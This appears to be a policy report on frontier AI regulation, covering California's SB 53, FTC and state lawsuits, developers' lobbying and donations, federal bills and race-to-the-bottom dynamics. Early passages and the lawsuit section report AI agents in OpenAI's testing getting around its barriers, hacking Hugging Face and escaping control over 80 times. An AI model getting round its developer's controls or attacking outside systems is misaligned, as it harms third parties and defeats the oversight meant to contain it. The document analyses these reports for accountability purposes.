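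Nobody died or was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. California's category for deception comes closest to covering the attack, since the agents did get around OpenAI's barriers, but a prosecutor would still have to show that this revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. The 72-hour deadline in New York's law probably would not have helped either, because that law borrows key definitions from California's.

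Even when a company must report an incident, the public may learn little about it. SB 53's transparency rules do not give the public full visibility (CalMatters, 2025). Companies send their incident reports to the emergency services office confidentially, along with summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. From 1 January 2027, the office must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

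### Who writes the standard

SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties but mostly lets the company choose them. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

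A company can also change its rules. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but the company does not need the state's approval. For example, a company that has promised to test its models every three months breaks the law if it misses a test, but not if it first changes the interval to six months and explains why. Anthropic issued several new versions of its policy in 2026 while SB 53 was in force, and the law did not prevent it from loosening a commitment in any of them.

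Lawmakers have good reasons to let companies write the first version. They know less than developers about how to test a model, and the best methods change faster than statutes. A self-written rule also gives employees and prosecutors a definite text to hold the company to. But The Midas Project argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are now writing the "(largely inadequate) standards they're graded against".

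The European code leaves companies less freedom. The AI Office sees the full framework and can question both whether it is adequate and whether the company followed it. New York's regulator might also be able to narrow companies' choices by writing rules, depending on how it interprets its powers.

### Allegations that OpenAI broke its own framework

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as reaching the company's High threshold for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as sabotage or deception by the model. The group also said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

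Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had strong hacking abilities and could also work on its own for long periods, but it acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous". Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a company may benefit from its own unclear drafting.

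After the attack on Hugging Face, critics pointed to a different possible breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model involved looked "awfully like" one that met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the model did meet that threshold, the framework required stronger safeguards before OpenAI developed it further. OpenAI later said it would review the incident under the framework.

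The Midas Project's September allegation is easier to check. In its SB 53 compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI said in May that it would assess each new model for four dangers and assign it a risk tier from one to three for each. The dangers are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

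OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. This is a partial answer, because OpenAI had tested the models for some of the same dangers under the older framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but it would still have to explain why its public reports left out a result that its own framework called for.

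The penalty could be small. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted each release's four missing tiers separately. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Models below the computing threshold

The two American laws may also miss some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

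Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53 as a company. One model above the threshold is enough, even if the company has only begun to train it, and Kaplan wrote of "most" Claude models rather than all of them. Anthropic must therefore keep a framework and follow it. But SB 53 requires the framework to cover only models above the threshold, and requires a public report only when a company releases such a model. If Anthropic's most capable model were below the threshold, the company could release it without the report. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but for a model below the threshold this would be voluntary.

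California's law adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that used for the original training. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for a model's original training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. If it uses 6 × 10^25 on each of two separate models, the law covers neither. The definition contains no reference to the potentially considerable computing power used to produce training data with another model.

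Better algorithms will make this problem worse. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model took 10^26 operations to train, an equally able model would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. After three years, it would fall below both.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, while California's Department of Technology can only suggest new definitions to the legislature. A simpler remedy would be to cover every general-purpose model from a company that passes the revenue test, though the law would then cover many harmless models.

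### Broken promises as deception

Consumer protection law applies regardless of how much computing power a developer uses. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the commission has a settled test for each.

A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

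A chief executive's statement that the company takes safety seriously is probably too vague to be deceptive, but a statement that its monitors run on every hacking test is a factual claim, and it is false if the monitors were off. It may be harder to show that such a claim is material. A hospital choosing an AI agent might care how the developer monitors its tests, but a person who uses ChatGPT for recipes probably would not. The break-in at Hugging Face did not result from its believing OpenAI's promises, so the test for unfairness fits its case better.

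The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that exposes the company to large fines for later violations. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, settled charges that it had broken privacy promises to its users and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A similar order could require an AI developer to follow its published safety policy for many years and bar it from loosening the policy on its own.

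The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in late September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The commission wants records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Its lawyers could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

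On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the commission's spokesperson did not name them. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny and warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. The commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

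Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices, and sought to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge has not yet ruled on that request. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume only with additional safeguards. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause.

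California's November suit against OpenAI relies more directly on safety promises. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

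The title page of that complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Using the older laws has practical advantages, because the Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53's reporting rule and because the older laws let a judge order changes in how a company operates, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for penalties.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

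On 12 November, four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups filed their own case in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

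The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The groups describe five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

Much of the evidence in the non-profits' case against five AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The non-profits accuse all five companies of warning people truthfully and then carrying on, whereas California accuses OpenAI of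 falsely reassuring people.

The groups have a difficult case. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending money to counter a threat to its existing mission, so the groups may be able to sue. They would then need to persuade a judge that existing law forbids building a very capable AI system, even though state lawmakers chose in SB 53 to regulate such systems through disclosure. A ban on hacking other people's computers would have a much firmer legal basis than a ban on developing new models. The companies had not filed a response by 13 November.

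### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

A prosecutor can prove that a company broke a precise promise more easily than a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to replace "every three months" with "regularly", or to leave the promise out. OpenAI's experience supports that advice. It set out a specific scheme of risk tiers in a document that California can enforce, and within four months a watchdog had accused it of breaking the law by not using the scheme.

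Fear of liability may also explain why OpenAI left its Safety Advisory Group's role out of that document. But companies were loosening their policies before these laws existed. Anthropic dropped several figures from its policy in October 2024, almost a year before California enacted SB 53.

A law that requires a safety framework limits how far a company can weaken its commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer must have a framework, and the framework must cover every subject the law lists. Deception law sets no such minimum, so a company can avoid the risk of breaking a promise by making none. SB 53 also protects statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

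In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and neither kind of law would have stopped it. Because the company announced the change, the public could hardly have relied on the old promise afterwards.

Liability may affect what executives say about AI's dangers more than what their companies promise to do about them. If the non-profits won mainly because executives had admitted that AI was dangerous, other executives would have a reason to stay quiet. But securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic's statement about insurers appeared in a disclosure of this kind.

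So far OpenAI has kept making public commitments while under investigation, such as its September promise to disclose incidents and its November pilots with outside assessors. It has apparently been less open with investigators. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If this is true, the threat of a lawsuit may be discouraging OpenAI from disclosing past failures more than from making new promises.

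Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum standard that every large developer must meet. They could then protect a company that promises more than that in good faith, provided it quickly discloses any promise it fails to keep. New York's regulator could consider such rules once the RAISE Act takes effect in January.

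## What developers ask lawmakers to do

Developers also try to influence the laws that will bind them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for regulation since 2023, but a general request doesn't commit a company to any specific rule. A company's letters about particular bills, lobbying and political donations are better evidence of what it wants.

### From the 2023 hearings to the state bills

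On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. In July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government security experts.

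Altman later moved away from licensing. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This is in tension with his 2023 proposal, because a licence is a form of approval and models had become much more capable by 2025. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because the proposal concerned models more powerful than those of 2023.

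Amodei's requests to lawmakers became more modest after 2023, then stricter again in 2026. For several years Anthropic mainly sought transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on jobs. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that such measures "are not enough" but had felt like all that was possible when most policymakers wanted to leave the industry alone. He then called for mandatory testing of models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This is closer to his 2023 testimony than to Anthropic's requests in between.

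California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter on 21 August 2024, arguing that it would drive talent out of California and that Congress should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk said that California should probably pass it.

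Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if lawmakers made changes, including limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made some of the changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The next year's bill, SB 53, dealt mostly with transparency and was much easier for companies to accept. The table compares four developers' positions on the two bills and on federal override of state law (preemption).

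| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal override of state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European agreements instead | Asked for it in March 2025 |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave it cautious support | Endorsed it before it passed | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws; accepts a narrow override in return for a strong federal law |
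| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it before it passed | Asked for it in March 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Lobbyists reportedly sought the ten-year freeze on its behalf |

Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 is real but fairly weak evidence, because the company would have to change little. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, once it closely resembled California's law.

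Opposing the ten-year freeze was harder, because President Trump's allies had put it in his main tax bill. In June 2025, Amodei argued in The New York Times that Congress should write transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. A few weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division have been less prominent in these debates. In December 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said separate rules in each state would halt the industry. That month, the SpaceX division sued California over a law requiring developers to summarise their training data.

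Federal lobbying records give limited evidence of what developers ask for. Companies must report each quarter how much they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not whether they support or oppose those bills. In 2024 OpenAI reported $1.76 million, Anthropic $720,000 and Meta about $24 million, though Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety.

### Money in the 2026 elections

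Political donations are easier to interpret, as long as gifts from a company, its executives and its investors are counted separately. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put the total from all three at over $180 million before the November midterms. Most of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to non-profit groups that do not have to name their donors.

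The two dominant networks are Leading the Future, which wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation, and Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules and is linked to three super PACs. The table lists the main disclosed gifts, counting those to Leading the Future up to 31 March 2026.

| Kind of donor | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
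| Company | Meta | Its own political committees | $1.9 million spent by 22 June |
| Company | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| Executive | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
| Employees | A few Anthropic staff | Defending Our Values PAC, part of the Public First network | $1,000 to $100,000 each |
| Investors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, of the firm Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million each |

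The figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and two Axios articles, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) and *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Those for Meta come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars through its California committee alone, according to Particle News' *AI Backers Launch $100 Million Election Drive as Meta Forms California PAC*.

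The super PAC Leading the Future had raised $75.54 million by the end of March, of which $75.1 million came from the Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and Perplexity. OpenAI itself could therefore have given at most $440,000 by then, though news reports such as *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) often describe the super PAC as backed by OpenAI. Two thirds of the money came from the investors Andreessen and Horowitz, and one third from Brockman, an OpenAI executive, and his wife. Brockman's gift does not prove what OpenAI's policy is, but senators can hardly ignore it when he or his colleagues ask for a strong safety law.

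Anthropic gave to Public First Action in its own name, which makes its intentions clearer. The group also has other large donors. It said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to *What AI companies want*, so three quarters of its money came from donors other than Anthropic.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent in the primaries, about 42%, went to supporting or opposing him. Bores lost in June. OpenAI had welcomed his law six months earlier, but a network that its president helped fund then spent heavily to defeat him.

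Both networks were more cautious in the general election, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes to a bipartisan backlash against AI. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

### The main federal bill

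In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* urged Congress to override burdensome state AI laws and not to create a new federal AI regulator. The legislative proposals that followed kept the override but added federal duties.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the director of CAISI, the government's testing centre, would license independent organisations to audit large developers twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that these auditors would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate and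 whether the company followed it. They would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the attorney general.

That would fix a central weakness of SB 53, which lets companies write their own standards. But Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft's override would turn the current floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override was broad enough to make the whole draft harmful. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

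*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The act is now the main AI safety bill before Congress.

The Senate has made less progress. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, opponents blocked a bill that would have made review of frontier models mandatory. According to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026), Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic may have thought the bill too weak or too strict.

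### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. It also urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wrote that any override "should be surgical".

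On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

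The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that standard is to meet. Even if officials had known in June that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, they would have struggled to show that $1 billion in damage was imminent, so the tests could have continued.

Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they assessed, provided that their fee was the same whatever they found. If they discovered an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it. But they would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

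Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found other problems with the draft. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. However, Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

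Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic had to defend its draft bill after it leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that its damage threshold came from California law. He promised to rewrite the override provisions to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he said the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, while guarding against abuse of the power.

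Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse after being forced to withdraw its models in June, but the comparison with workplace safety law does not support its draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that workplace safety law lets officials obtain a temporary order without first notifying the company. He proposed a similar rule for AI, under which the government could take a model down and the developer could then quickly challenge the order in court. This would protect the public during the dispute and still give the company a hearing.

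Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, and that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document with too broad an override. He admitted that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This makes it less likely that he knowingly asked for one thing in public and another in private. It is still a poor excuse, because lawmakers work from the text a company sends them, whether or not its CEO has read it.

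### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, on 30 November, Amodei published a much stricter outline for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever it began training the model or using it internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
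2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. **Speed limits on self-improvement.** A developer might, for example, have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
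5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The table compares the outline with the two bills. The entry on how the FRONTIER Act would deal with dangerous models describes the June draft that the act is based on.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Licensed by the government | Registered, but self-certified | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
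| Dangerous models | Auditors refer imminent catastrophic risks to the attorney general | The Commerce Department must prove an imminent catastrophe in court | The government can block an unacceptable risk through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides frontier safety laws such as SB 53, but not child-safety laws | Much the same, and also stops states suspending models over catastrophic risk | Not among the five |

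Amodei's outline reverses the leaked draft on its two most criticised points, the unlicensed evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model. It would also cover training and internal use. But Amodei calls it an "early outline", and terms such as "unacceptable risk" would need definitions before a court could apply them. The promised rewrite of the draft bill will show more clearly what Anthropic is willing to accept.

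The other developers have given critics less to examine. Khan reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI published a federal blueprint on 2 June and that Altman met congressional leaders that week. Google has proposed voluntary audits, a weaker measure than the compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act. Meta and Nvidia support open-weight models, and Nvidia has also lobbied against tighter controls on chip exports. All four companies can also let trade associations oppose a bill so that they don't have to attack it under their own names.

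### Whether the leaders want to shut out rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge is that Anthropic exaggerates AI's dangers to obtain rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulator.

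As critics charge, regulation can favor large developers over small ones. A safety law that cost every covered company $50 million a year would equal 5% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.25% of a $20 billion one. A licensing system like the one Altman proposed in 2023 could hurt newcomers even more, because they might have to wait for permission while established companies were already selling their models.

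Anthropic replies that its proposals exempt small companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A university or a young start-up would fall well below those limits. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the framework would cover more of Anthropic's own models than that law does.

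The exemption does not fully address the charge, because a start-up that had raised several billion dollars could be subject to the rules before it earned any revenue, and such companies are the most likely to challenge the leaders. Some rules could also be much harder for developers of open-weight models to follow, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

Proposals to slow AI development could also benefit the company making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. If every company had to slow down equally, the leader would keep its lead. Amodei also wants to stop China from buying advanced chips, using American data centres remotely or training on the outputs of American models. He presents these measures as a way to keep AI development safe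 within democracies, but they would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

The leaked draft does not fit well with the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals. It proposes cheap audits by evaluators who certify themselves, and it would make it harder for the government to block any company's model. The draft looks more like an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself from the government.

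### Whether support disappears when a bill arrives

The second charge, nearly the opposite of the first, is that companies favour regulation until someone writes a bill. OpenAI's record most strongly supports this charge. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 he warned against government approval while OpenAI sought relief from state laws. Meta and Google are easier to criticise for their positions on state bills but harder to accuse of inconsistency, because neither had asked for licensing.

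A company can have honest reasons to oppose a bill whose purpose it shares. A badly drafted duty can waste money without making anyone safer, and 50 different state laws would be harder to follow than one federal law. OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted federal rules, and it has since proposed some. This defence would be stronger if OpenAI had also backed an enforceable federal bill while asking to be excused from state ones.

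Anthropic's record is more mixed. It endorsed SB 53 and spent $20 million on the side that favours regulation, which suggests it isn't trying to prevent regulation. But it helped soften SB 1047 before giving it lukewarm support, and its only known federal bill was weaker than the one already before Congress. Amodei has argued that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single reckless company could put the public at risk. That is also a reason not to rely on a weak law, which might not stop such a company.

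### What evidence would settle the dispute

The amendments a company requests would reveal more than its endorsements do. If Anthropic and OpenAI published all the legislative text they sent to Congress, or congressional offices published it, outsiders could compare it with the companies' public statements, as they did with the leaked draft. A company that sincerely wanted a strong law would offer a workable replacement for each provision it opposed.

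A developer that was not seeking regulatory capture would support some rules that burdened it more than its competitors. For Anthropic, this might be a limit on the pace of AI development that held back the leader while others caught up. For OpenAI, it might be access for evaluators it did not choose, and for Meta, it could be testing before any release of open weights. If a company opposed every exemption for smaller rivals, or supported only duties it already met, the charge of capture would become more convincing.

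The new Congress will provide some of this evidence. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI regulation a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. A company could safely endorse a strict bill that it expected the president to veto, so its response would be stronger evidence if the bill had enough Republican votes to override a veto.

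## Competition and the proposal to slow down together

Until Congress passes a strong AI law, each developer decides how fast to advance its models, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the companies slow down together. He called this pacing, which means limiting how fast model capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

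### Why a cautious developer may not act alone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem with simple mathematics. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

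A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival therefore holds back only while

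s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without giving the rival a reason to overtake. At 0.4, the rival could win with a safety of 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it, but letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the rival would get 0.4 by winning with a safety of 0.4 and only 0.3 by holding back. So the leader stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, lead divided by enmity, for the top team's safety, with a maximum of 1.

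The basic case for an agreement is that both teams would do better if the rival could credibly promise not to overtake. The leader could then choose complete safety, which would raise its payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5.

A longer lead or less enmity also makes the race safer. In the example, a lead of 0.4 would allow a safety level of 0.8. More teams make the race more dangerous, because the second team is then likely to be closer behind the first. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is about 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability can also add to the danger. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chances would be 75% and 90%.

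These numbers are not forecasts. The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release many products and can lose customers or face lawsuits after an accident. It includes no government and assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a more reliable product may sell better. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that real teams might differ in their enmity, be unsure how capable or careful the others are, and adjust their choices over time.

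### Competition in company policy

Some developers' safety frameworks include a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a comparably dangerous model without those safeguards. OpenAI put one in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. The company must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

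Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote. If a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then press the US government to regulate. Google wrote in February 2025 that its use of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

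There is a sensible argument for such clauses, since a company protects few people by refusing dangerous help that anyone can already get from another company's model. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor released an equally capable model that blocked 60%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective than the competitor. The clause would stop it from dropping to 60%, but people would then have two weakly protected models to misuse.

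Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. The company gave three reasons: it was unsure, given the state of evaluation science, whether models had crossed some thresholds; the political climate had turned against regulation; and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

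In the race model's terms, Anthropic's old promise fixed its safety level regardless of its lead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which means only when its lead is long. The race model predicts that a rational company would do roughly this. Anthropic has therefore promised the least caution for a close race, when competitors are most likely to skimp on safety.

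Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that he worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute later urged Anthropic to restore the promise. Their criticism is strong because a promise to pause matters mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise it expected to break would have misled people.

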